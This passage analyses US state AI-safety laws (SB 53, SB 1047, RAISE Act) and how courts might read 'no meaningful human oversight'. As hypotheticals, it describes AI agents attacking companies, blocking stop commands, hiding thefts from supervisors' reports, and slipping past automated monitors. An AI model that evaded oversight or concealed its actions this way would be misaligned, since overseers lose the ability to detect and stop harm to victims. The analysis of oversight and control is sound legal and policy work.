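Harm does not count if a model was combined with other software and "did not materially contribute to the harm". This exclusion mostly protects developers whose models played a minor part. A broader version could have badly weakened the definition, because every agent combines a model with other software. If a faulty payroll program wipes out company accounts and the model only wrote the emails announcing payday, the exclusion should protect the model's developer. But it would not apply if the model chose which accounts to delete and other software carried out the commands.

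California (section 22757.16), New York (section 1423) and Illinois (section 25(c)) exclude lost equity value from the losses that count toward the threshold, in provisions separate from their definitions. If a cyberattack destroys $600 million of a company's property and its market value falls by $8 billion, only the $600 million counts, so the loss is below the threshold. Stealing shares should be different, because the owner loses the shares themselves and not just some of their value.

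The committee's September analysis listed the equity, public-information and federal-government exclusions among changes that narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. None of the exclusions covers testing or research, so an incident in which an agent causes more than $1 billion in damage does not fall outside the definition merely because it happened during an evaluation.

### New York, Illinois and a second California definition

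The final RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk in the same words as SB 53, apart from numbering, punctuation and spelling out the numbers. The Act is now part of New York's General Business Law, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) dates the current revision to 3 April 2026. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026) still had that version in mid-November.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) has the same thresholds, three kinds of conduct and exclusions. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

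The Illinois law takes its definition of AI from another Illinois law, on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. Its own list of definitions does not include the other states' phrase "varies in its level of autonomy". This should not affect what counts as a catastrophic risk.

In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine counted Illinois as the third state with a comprehensive law of this kind and expected a common approach to emerge among the states. Identical wording should help, because a California judgment on what "cyberattack" means would be an obvious starting point for a New York court, though not binding on it.

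California has a second definition of catastrophic risk in section 1107 of its Labor Code, which protects whistleblowers. It is nearly the same but refers to a "foundation model" instead of a "frontier model", so it has no compute threshold for the model. Suppose a company that has trained a frontier model also trains a small coding agent with 3.5 × 10^24 operations. The risk that this agent will carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack could count under the whistleblower rules, but not under the rules on safety plans.

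### Three attacks of $400 million

Suppose an unsupervised agent attacks three payment companies, and each loses $400 million of property. Assume that each event is clearly a cyberattack and that the developer's deployment of the model materially contributed to it. The total is:

3 × $400 million = $1.2 billion

Whether this exceeds the threshold depends on the number of incidents and on what the losses consist of.

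| How the losses are counted | Amount to compare with $1 billion | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate incidents | $400 million each | No |
| One incident | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| One incident, with $100 million of each loss due to falling share prices | $900 million | No |

SB 53 does not define "incident". If the agent used one flaw in shared software to enter all three companies within an hour, this would look like a single incident with three victims. If three customers ran separate agents several months apart, there would be three incidents, even if the agents used the same model.

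The difficult cases are in between. The agent might attack the first company on Monday, find a password there and use it to enter the second company a week later, and then do the same at the third. The attacks have a common cause, and each makes the next possible, but they happen at different times and in different places.

An earlier version of the bill would have easily covered three linked attacks by one agent. In its July 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised a definition that covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the three attacks are a natural example of a course of conduct. LegiScan's legislative record, *CA SB53* (2025), shows that the Assembly amended the bill on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. After these amendments, only "single incident" remained.

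A developer would argue that the legislature removed those words because it did not want to add up separate attacks. The Attorney General could reply that the instruction to interpret SB 53 liberally still applies, and that an incident such as a hostage-taking or an oil spill can last for weeks. The developer probably has the stronger case on the weekly attacks described above, but the Attorney General would have a better chance if the agent had kept running between the attacks and pursued the same goal throughout.

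Large numbers of agents raise the same problem. If 1,000 copies of one agent each steal $1.2 million on the same night, the total is again $1.2 billion. The thefts would look like one incident if they resulted from a shared instruction or flaw, but like many if a thousand unrelated users happened to get similar results.

The number of incidents matters more for deciding whether a catastrophe has already happened than for assessing future risk. After the first $400 million attack, the developer knows what its model can do to one payment company. If ten such companies rely on the same software supplier, the agent might be able to attack them all in one night and cause $4 billion in losses. That would be a single incident on almost any reading, so the developer could have a catastrophic risk to manage even though no actual attack had crossed the threshold.

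## How the autonomous-conduct clause was drafted

The autonomous-conduct clause began in an earlier California bill, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. In a little over two years, legislators in California and New York replaced the word "autonomously" with a test of human oversight, tightened that test, and narrowed the crimes covered from a very broad class to four.

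| Date | Bill | Oversight wording | Conduct wording | Damage threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | SB 1047 as introduced | "autonomously" | Anything that "would violate the Penal Code if undertaken by a human" | $500 million |
| 5 June 2024 | SB 1047 as amended | "autonomously" | A violation of the Penal Code, assuming the "necessary" mental state, that injures someone or steals or harms property | $500 million |
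| 18 June 2024 | SB 1047 with a committee's amendments | "autonomously" | "a serious or violent felony", assuming the "requisite mental state" | Mass casualties or $500 million |
| 28–29 August 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | A crime that requires "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" and results in death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss | Mass casualties or $500 million |
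| June 2025 | RAISE Act as passed | "no meaningful human intervention" | A crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| 5 September 2025 | SB 53, final amendments | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | A cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
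| 27 March 2026 | RAISE Act as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |

The table shows only the part of each bill that became today's clause. SB 1047 also covered weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in separate provisions that had no oversight test.

### The first drafts of SB 1047

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined a "hazardous capability" as a model's ability to enable any of four kinds of harm. One was damage of $500 million or more caused by a model acting "autonomously" in a way that would break California's Penal Code if a human did it. The bill did not define "autonomously".

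This version covered every offence in the Penal Code, including minor ones, so the $500 million threshold was its main limit. The clause also covered only damage, so if an agent had killed 200 people, a court would have had to assign a dollar value to their deaths or rely on the bill's fourth kind of harm, a catch-all for other threats of comparable severity.

The definition had greater consequences than under SB 53. A developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability had to be able to shut the model down completely, and could not train it if there was an unreasonable risk that "an individual, or the covered model itself" might use such a capability to cause one of the harms. The drafters were therefore already treating the model as something that could cause harm on its own, apart from anyone using it.

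The first version did not mention autonomy in its definition of AI. By 20 March the definition referred to a system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing. The committee wanted to harmonise the many existing definitions of AI, and it compared several, including the OECD's. The references to autonomy in the definition and in the harm clause therefore have different origins.

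The legislative papers explain the interest in autonomous conduct only in general terms. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), opens with a letter from current and former OpenAI employees warning of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems". The committee described the bill as a strong framework for oversight against that danger. This explains why a bill about catastrophes would cover models acting alone, but not why it would compare their conduct with crimes.

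### The June amendments

By early June, the clause had become more specific. The model's conduct had to injure someone, or steal or harm property, and the hypothetical human who did the same thing had to have "the necessary mental state". The privacy committee then proposed further changes, and Wiener accepted them at the June hearing, according to CalMatters, which publishes transcripts of legislative hearings.

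The committee added mass casualties as an alternative to $500 million of damage. It also limited the crimes to serious or violent felonies, which California lists by statute. The lists include murder, robbery and arson but not ordinary theft or fraud. The February version would have covered an agent that moved $700 million out of other people's bank accounts. The June version would probably have covered this only through the catch-all or, if the agent had hacked into the banks, through the separate cyberattack provision.

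Both June versions presumed that the imaginary human had the required state of mind, a question that SB 53 leaves open. This rule was simple, but it meant that an agent's fatal mistake could count as murder. The wording about mental state was removed before the legislature passed the bill and was never restored.

Another committee amendment shows that legislators had thought about harm from a model's own actions. The bill had covered a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that this might exclude a stabbing spree by an autonomous robot, because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. Wiener and the bill's sponsors had wanted to exclude only information that was easy to find elsewhere, so the committee limited the exemption to publicly accessible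 information.

The committee admitted that its version of the exclusion did not address online information that originally came from another advanced model. The text the legislature passed in August required a source other than a model covered by the bill. SB 53 has a similar exclusion, which requires a source other than a foundation model.

### From "autonomously" to "limited human oversight"

The California Legislature passed SB 1047 on 28 and 29 August 2024. The harm clause in the final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped the word "autonomously" and covered a model that "acts with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". It also replaced serious and violent felonies with any crime in the Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or soliciting or assisting such a crime.

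The documents show that the wording changed between the June hearing and the end of August, but not who asked for the change. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, listed the changes announced in mid-August in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He covered amendments to enforcement, open-source models, auditing, whistleblowing and the exceptions to critical harm, but did not mention the oversight test. Since he described even fairly small clarifications, the test had probably entered the bill earlier, most likely in the amendments of 3 July, though his overview may have left something out.

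The reason for the change is also uncertain, though a commitment Wiener made in June may explain it. According to the privacy committee's analysis, he agreed to keep adjusting the language to clarify the bill and align its terminology with industry standards, "without affecting the overall impact of the bill". Replacing one undefined adverb with three things a court could look for would fit that commitment.

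The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which covers the August text, supports the idea that the new words were meant to clarify. It still describes the clause as covering a model that "autonomously engages in conduct that would be criminal if undertaken by a human". Its description of the cyberattack provision follows the newer wording, so its writers had updated at least part of the summary. They may have thought the two phrases meant the same thing.

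But the bill kept "autonomously" in its incident-reporting rule. Developers had to report certain "artificial intelligence safety incidents" within 72 hours, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Courts often assume that different words in the same law have different meanings, so a lawyer could have argued that acting "autonomously" and acting with "limited" oversight were separate tests.

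The new phrase probably covered more than the old one, whether or not the drafters intended it to. An agent might run a trading business for a month while its owner reads a short report every Friday. Some people would hesitate to call the agent autonomous because someone is checking on it, but few would deny that the oversight is limited. The new phrase also shifted attention from the model to the people around it, whose conduct is easier to prove.

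The change in which crimes counted was a clearer expansion of the June text. Ordinary theft and fraud counted again because they require intent, and including gross negligence brought in some accidents. A human who ran a chemical plant so carelessly that 60 people died might be guilty of involuntary manslaughter, so that version of the clause could have covered an agent that did the same, though today's clause would not.

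### The veto and the working group

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he wrote could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to basic functions of a large model. He argued that any regulation should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do and adapt as those systems change.

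None of these objections concerned the clause on autonomous conduct. His complaint about high-risk settings comes closest, since the amount of supervision is one aspect of how people use a system. But in SB 1047 supervision only helped define the harm to be avoided. It did not determine which models the bill covered, and it does not in SB 53 either.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June.

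The group recommended that developers be more open about their safety practices and testing, that outside experts be able to check developers' claims, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also wanted a system for reporting harmful events after a model's release, like those in aviation and medicine. It advised against basing the law's scope on a single measure, such as company size or training compute, and wanted the state to be able to update its thresholds.

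The report noted growing evidence about loss of control, but it took no position on any particular bill and proposed no wording for one. It accounts well for SB 53's requirements for developers, which are mostly disclosure and reporting. It does little to explain the list of four crimes or the phrase "no meaningful human oversight", because it recommended neither.

### From dangerous capabilities to catastrophic risk in SB 53

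Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the group had finished. The early bill protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster, but it did not require developers to publish safety plans. It used a threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. In July, after the group's final report, he added most of the duties on developers. By then the bill's supporters included its sponsors, the advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups would drop their opposition only if the legislature amended it.

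For part of that summer, the bill defined catastrophic risk in two parts, one covering the scale of the harm and the other listing the dangerous capabilities that could lead to it. The September amendments combined them, so catastrophic risk now requires an incident in which a model is "doing" one of three things.

The change in wording can affect whether an incident is covered. A model has a capability even when it isn't using it. Suppose a model can carry out a theft alone, but a criminal supervises every transfer when it steals $2 billion. Under the two-step definition, a lawyer could have argued that the theft involved a dangerous capability, because the model was able to do all this by itself. The final wording looks at how the model acted during the theft, so the criminal's supervision takes the theft outside the autonomous-conduct clause.

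The September text, as summarised by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also uses the phrase "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" where SB 1047 had "limited" oversight, which makes this part of the definition harder to meet. The legislature had by then made the casualty threshold easier to meet by lowering it to more than 50 people, about half the earlier figure.

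Encode told CalMatters, for *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, that Newsom's office had helped shape the final amendments. The office is therefore a plausible source of the stricter oversight test, especially after Newsom's objections to SB 1047, but Encode's statement doesn't connect it to that wording. Business groups and OpenAI still opposed the bill after the clause was narrowed, and wanted a national policy.

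### New York's first version

Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and both houses passed it in June. Its structure was much closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It used the term "critical harm" and would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm.

Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in one of two ways. One was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The other was conduct by a model that acted with "no meaningful human intervention", if the same conduct by a human would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The description of these crimes came almost word for word from SB 1047, with New York's penal law in place of California's.

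The oversight test was new. New York's bill contained the phrase "no meaningful" about three months before SB 53's final amendments, while both bills were before their legislatures. California's drafters may have borrowed the phrase and added it to the three nouns from SB 1047. The similar wording suggests they did, but it could also come from lawyers and advocates who worked on both bills.

The first version of New York's test was broader than California's in one respect, because it mentioned only intervention. Suppose an engineer watches everything an agent does on a screen but cannot stop it. She oversees the agent without intervening, so that version could have covered its conduct. The present wording also requires that there be no meaningful oversight, so her watching might take the conduct outside the clause.

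The first version also had a rule for harm that another person inflicts. Such harm counted against the developer only if three things were true:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing it;
- the person's action was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities;
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

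This rule mattered mostly for weapons, where a person usually carries out the final act. SB 53 has no similar rule, and New York dropped the rule from its law when it adopted California's definition.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it the following year, as New York governors often do. She said the law built on California's framework and would give the leading technology states a common benchmark. The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk".

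The wish for a common standard is therefore a documented reason for the change as a whole. But New York adopted the clause's details as part of a package, so this reason does not show that anyone there had concluded that naming four crimes was better than covering a broad class of them, or that the clause should exclude supervised conduct.

### What the changes added and removed

The table below compares three versions, using events that each cause $1.5 billion in property damage or loss. That amount is above every threshold, so only the conduct and oversight wording can affect the answer.

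| Event | SB 1047 as passed | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent steals from bank customers while a clerk skims a daily summary | Yes | Probably | Only if the skimming is not meaningful oversight |
| An unsupervised agent deliberately wrecks refinery equipment that it is allowed to control | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| An unsupervised agent breaks into thousands of shops' computers and destroys their records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
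| A hacker approves each step while a model attacks a power grid | Yes, under the separate cyberattack provision | No | No |
| An agent blocks its stop command and misdirects payments by mistake while staff watch | Perhaps, under the catch-all | No | Yes, under the control-evasion clause |

The stricter oversight test narrows the clause. Almost every commercial agent has someone responsible for it, but many agents get only limited attention from that person. Such limited supervision hardly helped a developer argue under SB 1047 that a risk fell outside the definition, but under the present wording the developer can argue that even modest supervision was meaningful.

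The short list of crimes probably excludes more conduct than the autonomy requirement does, since an offence that isn't listed doesn't count however autonomously the model acts. The list is clear because its four crimes are familiar, while the earlier class required someone to work out from the penal code which offences need intent, recklessness or gross negligence. But a list that included arson and criminal damage would have been just as clear.

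New York's June 2025 version covered the attack on the shops without using the word "cyberattack", because breaking into a computer system is a crime there and generally requires intent. Once the legislature cut the list to murder, assault, extortion and theft, it had to mention cyberattacks separately to keep many of them covered. The addition mostly makes up for the shorter list, although it may also cover a few attacks that do not fit the state's computer offences.

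California's vetoed SB 1047 had a provision for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" them, whether or not a person was in charge. SB 53, which became law, covers cyberattacks on any target, but only when no human meaningfully oversees the model. It therefore does not cover a hacker who uses a model to black out a city, though SB 1047 would have.

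The committee papers do not explain this change. One possible reason is that legislators wanted to leave attacks by people to the criminal law, which can punish the person responsible. The California Chamber of Commerce made a related argument against SB 1047, quoted in the privacy committee's June 2024 analysis. The Chamber wrote that liability "should rest with the user who intended to do harm", because a developer could not foresee or block every use of its model. A clause limited to unsupervised conduct largely meets that objection for cyberattacks. But SB 53 still covers models that help people make weapons, so its drafters did not apply the principle consistently.

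It is also possible that the drafters put cyberattacks and crimes into one clause to save words and did not notice that the oversight test would then apply to both. This is easy to miss in the final sentence because "with no meaningful human oversight" comes before the whole list. The September 2025 analysis discussed attacks by people but did not mention the gap, which makes a drafting mistake somewhat more likely than a deliberate policy.

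The control-evasion clause is the clearest expansion. SB 1047 required developers to report the escape of a model's weights, but neither its list of critical harms nor New York's first version mentioned a model evading control. The new clause covers some harm that is neither criminal nor unsupervised, such as the misdirected payments in the table. It may also cover some cases that the stricter oversight test removed, because someone might still be observing a model that has escaped its operators' control.

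SB 53 dropped the catch-all for "other grave harms" of comparable severity. That provision could have covered a wrecked refinery or a kind of disaster nobody had thought of, but developers would have had to guess what else it included. Without it, the definition is more predictable and covers only the listed kinds of conduct.

The thresholds also moved in both directions. The financial threshold doubled from $500 million in SB 1047 to $1 billion in SB 53, so a theft of $700 million no longer met the definition. SB 53 also replaced the undefined phrase "mass casualties" with a number. In New York, the amendment lowered the minimum from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 51. An unsupervised agent that murdered 60 people would therefore meet the amended definition but not the original, even though most of the other changes narrowed the clause.

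## What "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" means

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and no court or regulator appears to have interpreted the phrase as of mid-November 2026. Readers therefore have to infer its meaning from ordinary English, the rest of each law and, more cautiously, similar tests in other fields. On the most sensible reading, a person's involvement is meaningful if they pay attention to the harmful conduct, understand roughly what the model is doing, and can still stop or change it.

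### No official interpretation so far

Developers report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through its web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The page repeats parts of SB 53 and links to the full text, but does not explain the oversight test. Cal OES probably could not clarify the test by regulation, because in AGORA's copy of the law it may adopt regulations only on the federal rules that developers may follow in place of California's reporting duty.

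New York is more likely to produce an answer first, because its Department of Financial Services can adopt rules. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the department's guidance so far concerns registration and filing deadlines, and that the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. A New York rule would probably influence California, because the two states' definitions match.

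Court rulings may be rare because victims of an attack cannot sue under either law. In California, the first case might come from an employee who claims a developer punished them for warning about a catastrophic risk. Until then, developers mostly have to interpret the phrase themselves.

Law firms have summarised the phrase differently. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) mentions only "meaningful human oversight", and Davis Polk mentions only "meaningful human intervention". Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* drops "meaningful", giving "no human oversight". Another article in the National Law Review replaces "meaningful" with "significant" and applies the test only to large-scale cyberattacks.

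These short client summaries are probably not carefully considered interpretations, but a developer that relied on one could misjudge whether the clause applies. Under Mondaq's version, the clause would not cover an agent's conduct if a clerk glanced at its work once a week. Under Davis Polk's, the clause would still cover the conduct if an engineer watched every step but never needed to act.

### What each word adds

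Intervention is the most specific of the three nouns. It means affecting what the agent does, such as by approving or rejecting a step, changing the instructions or stopping the run. Someone who could have stopped the agent but never did has not intervened, though they may have overseen it.

Supervision usually means directing someone's work and taking responsibility for it, as a site manager does with a building crew. Oversight can be more distant. A compliance team that reviews the work of 50 agents and can order changes oversees them, even if it does not assign their tasks. Courts generally try to give each word in a list its own meaning, but very few cases would depend on the difference between oversight and supervision.

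The phrase "no A, B, or C" normally means that all three are absent. For example, a sign that says "no food, drink, or smoking" forbids each of them. So conduct falls outside the clause if any one of oversight, intervention, or supervision by a human is present in a meaningful form.

The Attorney General could argue that the absence of any one of oversight, intervention, or supervision is enough, relying on the instruction to interpret SB 53 liberally. But an operator who watched an agent closely and had no reason to interrupt it would have provided no intervention, so under that reading the clause would oddly treat the agent as if no one had watched it.

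"Meaningful" most naturally describes all three nouns. It excludes involvement that exists only on paper, such as naming a responsible employee who never looks at the agent. It also excludes involvement by a person who cannot affect the outcome, for instance because the agent finishes each action before showing it to anyone.

But oversight can be poor and still be meaningful. SB 1047 covered conduct with "limited" oversight, and the change to "no meaningful" would have had no effect unless some limited oversight now counts as meaningful. A tired operator who reads and considers each request but makes a bad decision has still provided meaningful oversight. If bad decisions ruled out meaningful oversight, almost every disaster would count as unsupervised.

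California's legislators had a more precise description of human oversight available in SB 833, a bill on AI in critical infrastructure. The Assembly committee that analysed SB 53 also considered this bill in July 2025 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 833*, 2025). The bill would have required state agencies using AI to run such infrastructure to have a person monitor the system in real time and approve each plan or action before the system carried it out. If prior approval was too disruptive, the agency could have reviewed the system's actions periodically instead, but it would still have had to monitor the system in real time.

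SB 833 passed the Senate 37–0 but stalled in the Assembly. LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025) shows that the Assembly Appropriations Committee postponed the bill's hearing in August 2025. The bill set out what agencies should do, so an agency could have fallen short of it and still provided some meaningful oversight. It is more useful as evidence that legislators did not see step-by-step approval as the only form of human oversight.

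### Whose oversight counts, and of what

The autonomous-conduct clause does not specify who must oversee the model. The control-evasion clause directly after it refers to the "frontier developer or user". The drafters could have used those words in both clauses, so the natural inference is that any person's oversight can count, including that of a company that builds an agent on someone else's model.

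The better reading is that human involvement counts only if the person has some authority over the agent, whether through its instructions, its permissions or the ability to shut it down. Suppose an agent attacks a bank, and the bank's security staff watch the intrusion and block some of its connections. They have intervened in the ordinary sense of the word, but if a victim's defence counted, an attack would fall outside the clause whenever someone noticed it and fought back, which can't be what the legislators wanted.

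For the same reason, a developer's general monitoring should not be enough. Many developers that host their own models scan the traffic for misuse. If that counted as oversight of everything their models do, the clause would hardly apply to hosted models. The developer's staff meaningfully oversee an attack only once they have noticed the suspicious activity and can act on it.

An attacker is a harder case, because people usually think of oversight as protection against harm, and a criminal who directs an agent has no interest in preventing that harm. But the words themselves do not specify a purpose. A gang leader can supervise a burglary, and a person who approves each step of a cyberattack is plainly intervening in it. A court could hold that only oversight aimed at preventing harm is "meaningful", and the liberal-interpretation rule would give that reading some support. But the reading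 would depend heavily on one adjective, and it would cover almost every cyberattack that a criminal carries out through a model, however closely the criminal directed it.

The clause also refers to a model "engaging in conduct" without meaningful oversight, so the oversight has to cover the relevant conduct, which is the cyberattack or crime. Careful supervision of the agent's other work isn't enough. For example, if a manager checked an accounting agent every morning for a month, but the agent emptied customers' accounts in 40 minutes one night, nobody was overseeing the theft.

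The same is true if the manager was at her desk but the agent's reports left out the transfers. She was supervising the accounting work but had no chance to recognise the theft. A developer would prefer to assess the whole month, which would make the agent seem well supervised, but then routine checks on harmless work could excuse an attack that nobody saw.

### Instructions, approvals, logs and monitors

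Nearly every agent starts with a person's instruction. If that instruction counted as supervision, the clause would cover little beyond models that act without instructions or against them. A person who tells an agent to "increase our advertising revenue" does not, by doing so, control whether it hacks a competitor to achieve that.

An instruction to attack a named company is a harder case, since the person has chosen the crime and the victim. But choosing a goal is different from overseeing how the agent pursues it. A person who sends the instruction and goes to bed cannot notice that the agent has spread from one company's network to 300 others. The clause should cover that attack, although the person who started it would also be guilty of a crime.

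**Approval without understanding.** An approval should count only if the person had enough information and knowledge to understand what they were approving. A software engineer who reads a command and sees that it will delete a database has meaningfully intervened, but a receptionist who clicks "allow" on the same command probably has not. An expert who could have understood the request but clicked without reading it is a harder case. Her approval should not count either, because the clause concerns whether oversight took place, not whether it was possible.

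**Reviewing logs afterwards.** Reading a log cannot supervise conduct that has already ended, but it can affect conduct that continues. Suppose an agent steals $150 million a night for ten nights, and its operator studies the log after the third night, understands it and lets the agent carry on. The unsupervised thefts total:

3 × $150 million = $450 million

The other $1.05 billion was stolen while someone knew about the thefts and could have stopped them. A developer could argue that the unsupervised conduct caused less than $1 billion in losses and so falls below the threshold. If the operator skimmed the log and missed the transfers, all $1.5 billion would count.

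**Automated monitors.** A program that watches an agent is not human oversight, even if it works better than a person. Elsewhere, SB 53 requires large developers' safety plans to address models "circumventing oversight mechanisms", a phrase that can include software because it doesn't specify "human". The word "human" in the autonomous-conduct clause suggests that software alone is not enough.

Many companies combine automated monitoring with human review. A monitor might check a million actions and send 200 suspicious ones to an employee, who reviews each one carefully. The employee meaningfully oversees those 200. If the monitor misses the first step of a cyberattack, that step is among the 999,800 actions that no person saw.

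An excellent monitor that blocks attacks automatically therefore does not affect whether an attack that gets through was unsupervised. But it makes such an attack less likely, so it can still affect whether the risk is "material".

### Four comparable tests

Other rules have more guidance on what people must contribute to an automated process.

| Standard | Where it applies | What the person has to do |
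|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on someone in the EU | Consider the relevant data, with the authority and competence to change the decision |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Be able to understand, monitor, override and stop the system |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Significant decisions about consumers, such as those on loans or jobs | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision |
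| Meaningful human control | International debate on autonomous weapons | Make an informed and timely judgement about the use of force |

The GDPR guidance is the most useful on token human involvement. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's group of data-protection authorities, wrote in its 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that companies cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies a computer's result without actually influencing it, the decision is still solely automated.

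Courts have taken a similar approach. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff played little more than a symbolic part in decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. In the *SCHUFA* case later that year, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even when a person at the lender is involved.

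The United Kingdom has since adopted language very close to the American wording in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The government can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful, and New York's financial department could do the same through its own rules.

California's privacy regulations probably offer the best checklist for meaningful human oversight under SB 53. They come from the same state, took effect in January 2026, and require the human overseer to have relevant knowledge, actually analyze the output, and have the authority to act on that analysis. A receptionist who cannot read a command lacks the knowledge, an expert who clicks without reading does no analysis, and an employee whose manager forbids her to stop the agent lacks the authority. But the regulations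 do not bind anyone interpreting SB 53, and a court might hesitate to apply a privacy test to a law about catastrophes.

The GDPR and California's privacy rules also differ from the state clause in that they concern a decision about a particular person, which usually waits until someone has reviewed it. An agent may take thousands of small steps, none of which looks like a decision to steal. A reviewer could understand each step and still miss that together they amount to theft. For agents, the checklist therefore has to include enough context to recognise the overall conduct.

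Article 14 of the AI Act deals with this better because it covers a system throughout its use. It warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and calls for overseers to have a stop button or something similar. Oversight measures must also match the system's risks and level of autonomy.

Article 14 tells providers how to design high-risk systems, but a person can still meaningfully oversee a system that falls short of it. For example, an operator might monitor an agent attentively without any training on automation bias. Treating Article 14 as the minimum for meaningful oversight would make any less-than-ideal oversight count as "meaningless", which would nearly restore SB 1047's test of limited oversight.

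In the weapons debate, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued in a 2016 briefing for Article 36, a British campaign group, that pressing a "fire" button on a computer's prompting, without real awareness, is not human control in any substantive sense. Like the data-protection guidance, they distinguish the physical act of approving from informed approval. They also wanted human control over individual attacks, which fits the view that someone has to oversee the harmful conduct itself.

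Weapons are also the only one of the four fields in which the person in control usually intends the harm. A commander who chooses a target, understands the likely effects and can call off the strike has meaningful control of it, even though the strike is meant to kill. If the same idea applies to SB 53, an attacker can meaningfully oversee an agent. The comparison is limited because the weapons debate aims to keep people responsible for lawful uses of force, and "meaningful human control" has no settled legal definition. The US Department of Defense instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

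### Four cases

In each of the following cases, an agent breaks into a payment company and destroys $1.5 billion of property. Only the human involvement differs.

| Human involvement | Is there meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision? | Inside the clause? |
|---|---|---|
| A user gives the agent a general task on Friday and returns on Monday | No | Yes |
| A user reads, understands and approves every step | Yes | No |
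| An employee approves every step as a matter of routine | Probably not, if she could not realistically assess the requests | Probably |
| An attacker chooses the target and approves the move to each new stage | Probably | Probably not |

The clause fits the first case best. It would still apply even though the user had paid for the agent, owned the computer it ran on and could have logged in at any time. The second case is just as clear. The user's intentions matter in a police investigation, but they do not change the result here.

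Suppose the employee who routinely approves requests receives 2,400 of them in an eight-hour shift, or one every 12 seconds, and approves them all. Twelve seconds is enough time to recognise a request to rename a file, but not to work out what a 200-line script does. If the attack depended on such a script, her approval was not meaningful oversight.

If she had refused 60 requests that day, or if the screen had displayed a plain warning that the agent was about to enter another company's network, that would be evidence of meaningful oversight. A record of what she saw, how long she took and how often she refused would be much more useful than the company's written policy. The model's developer may have none of these records, because the employee works for its customer.

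### An attacker at a few decision points: GTG-1002

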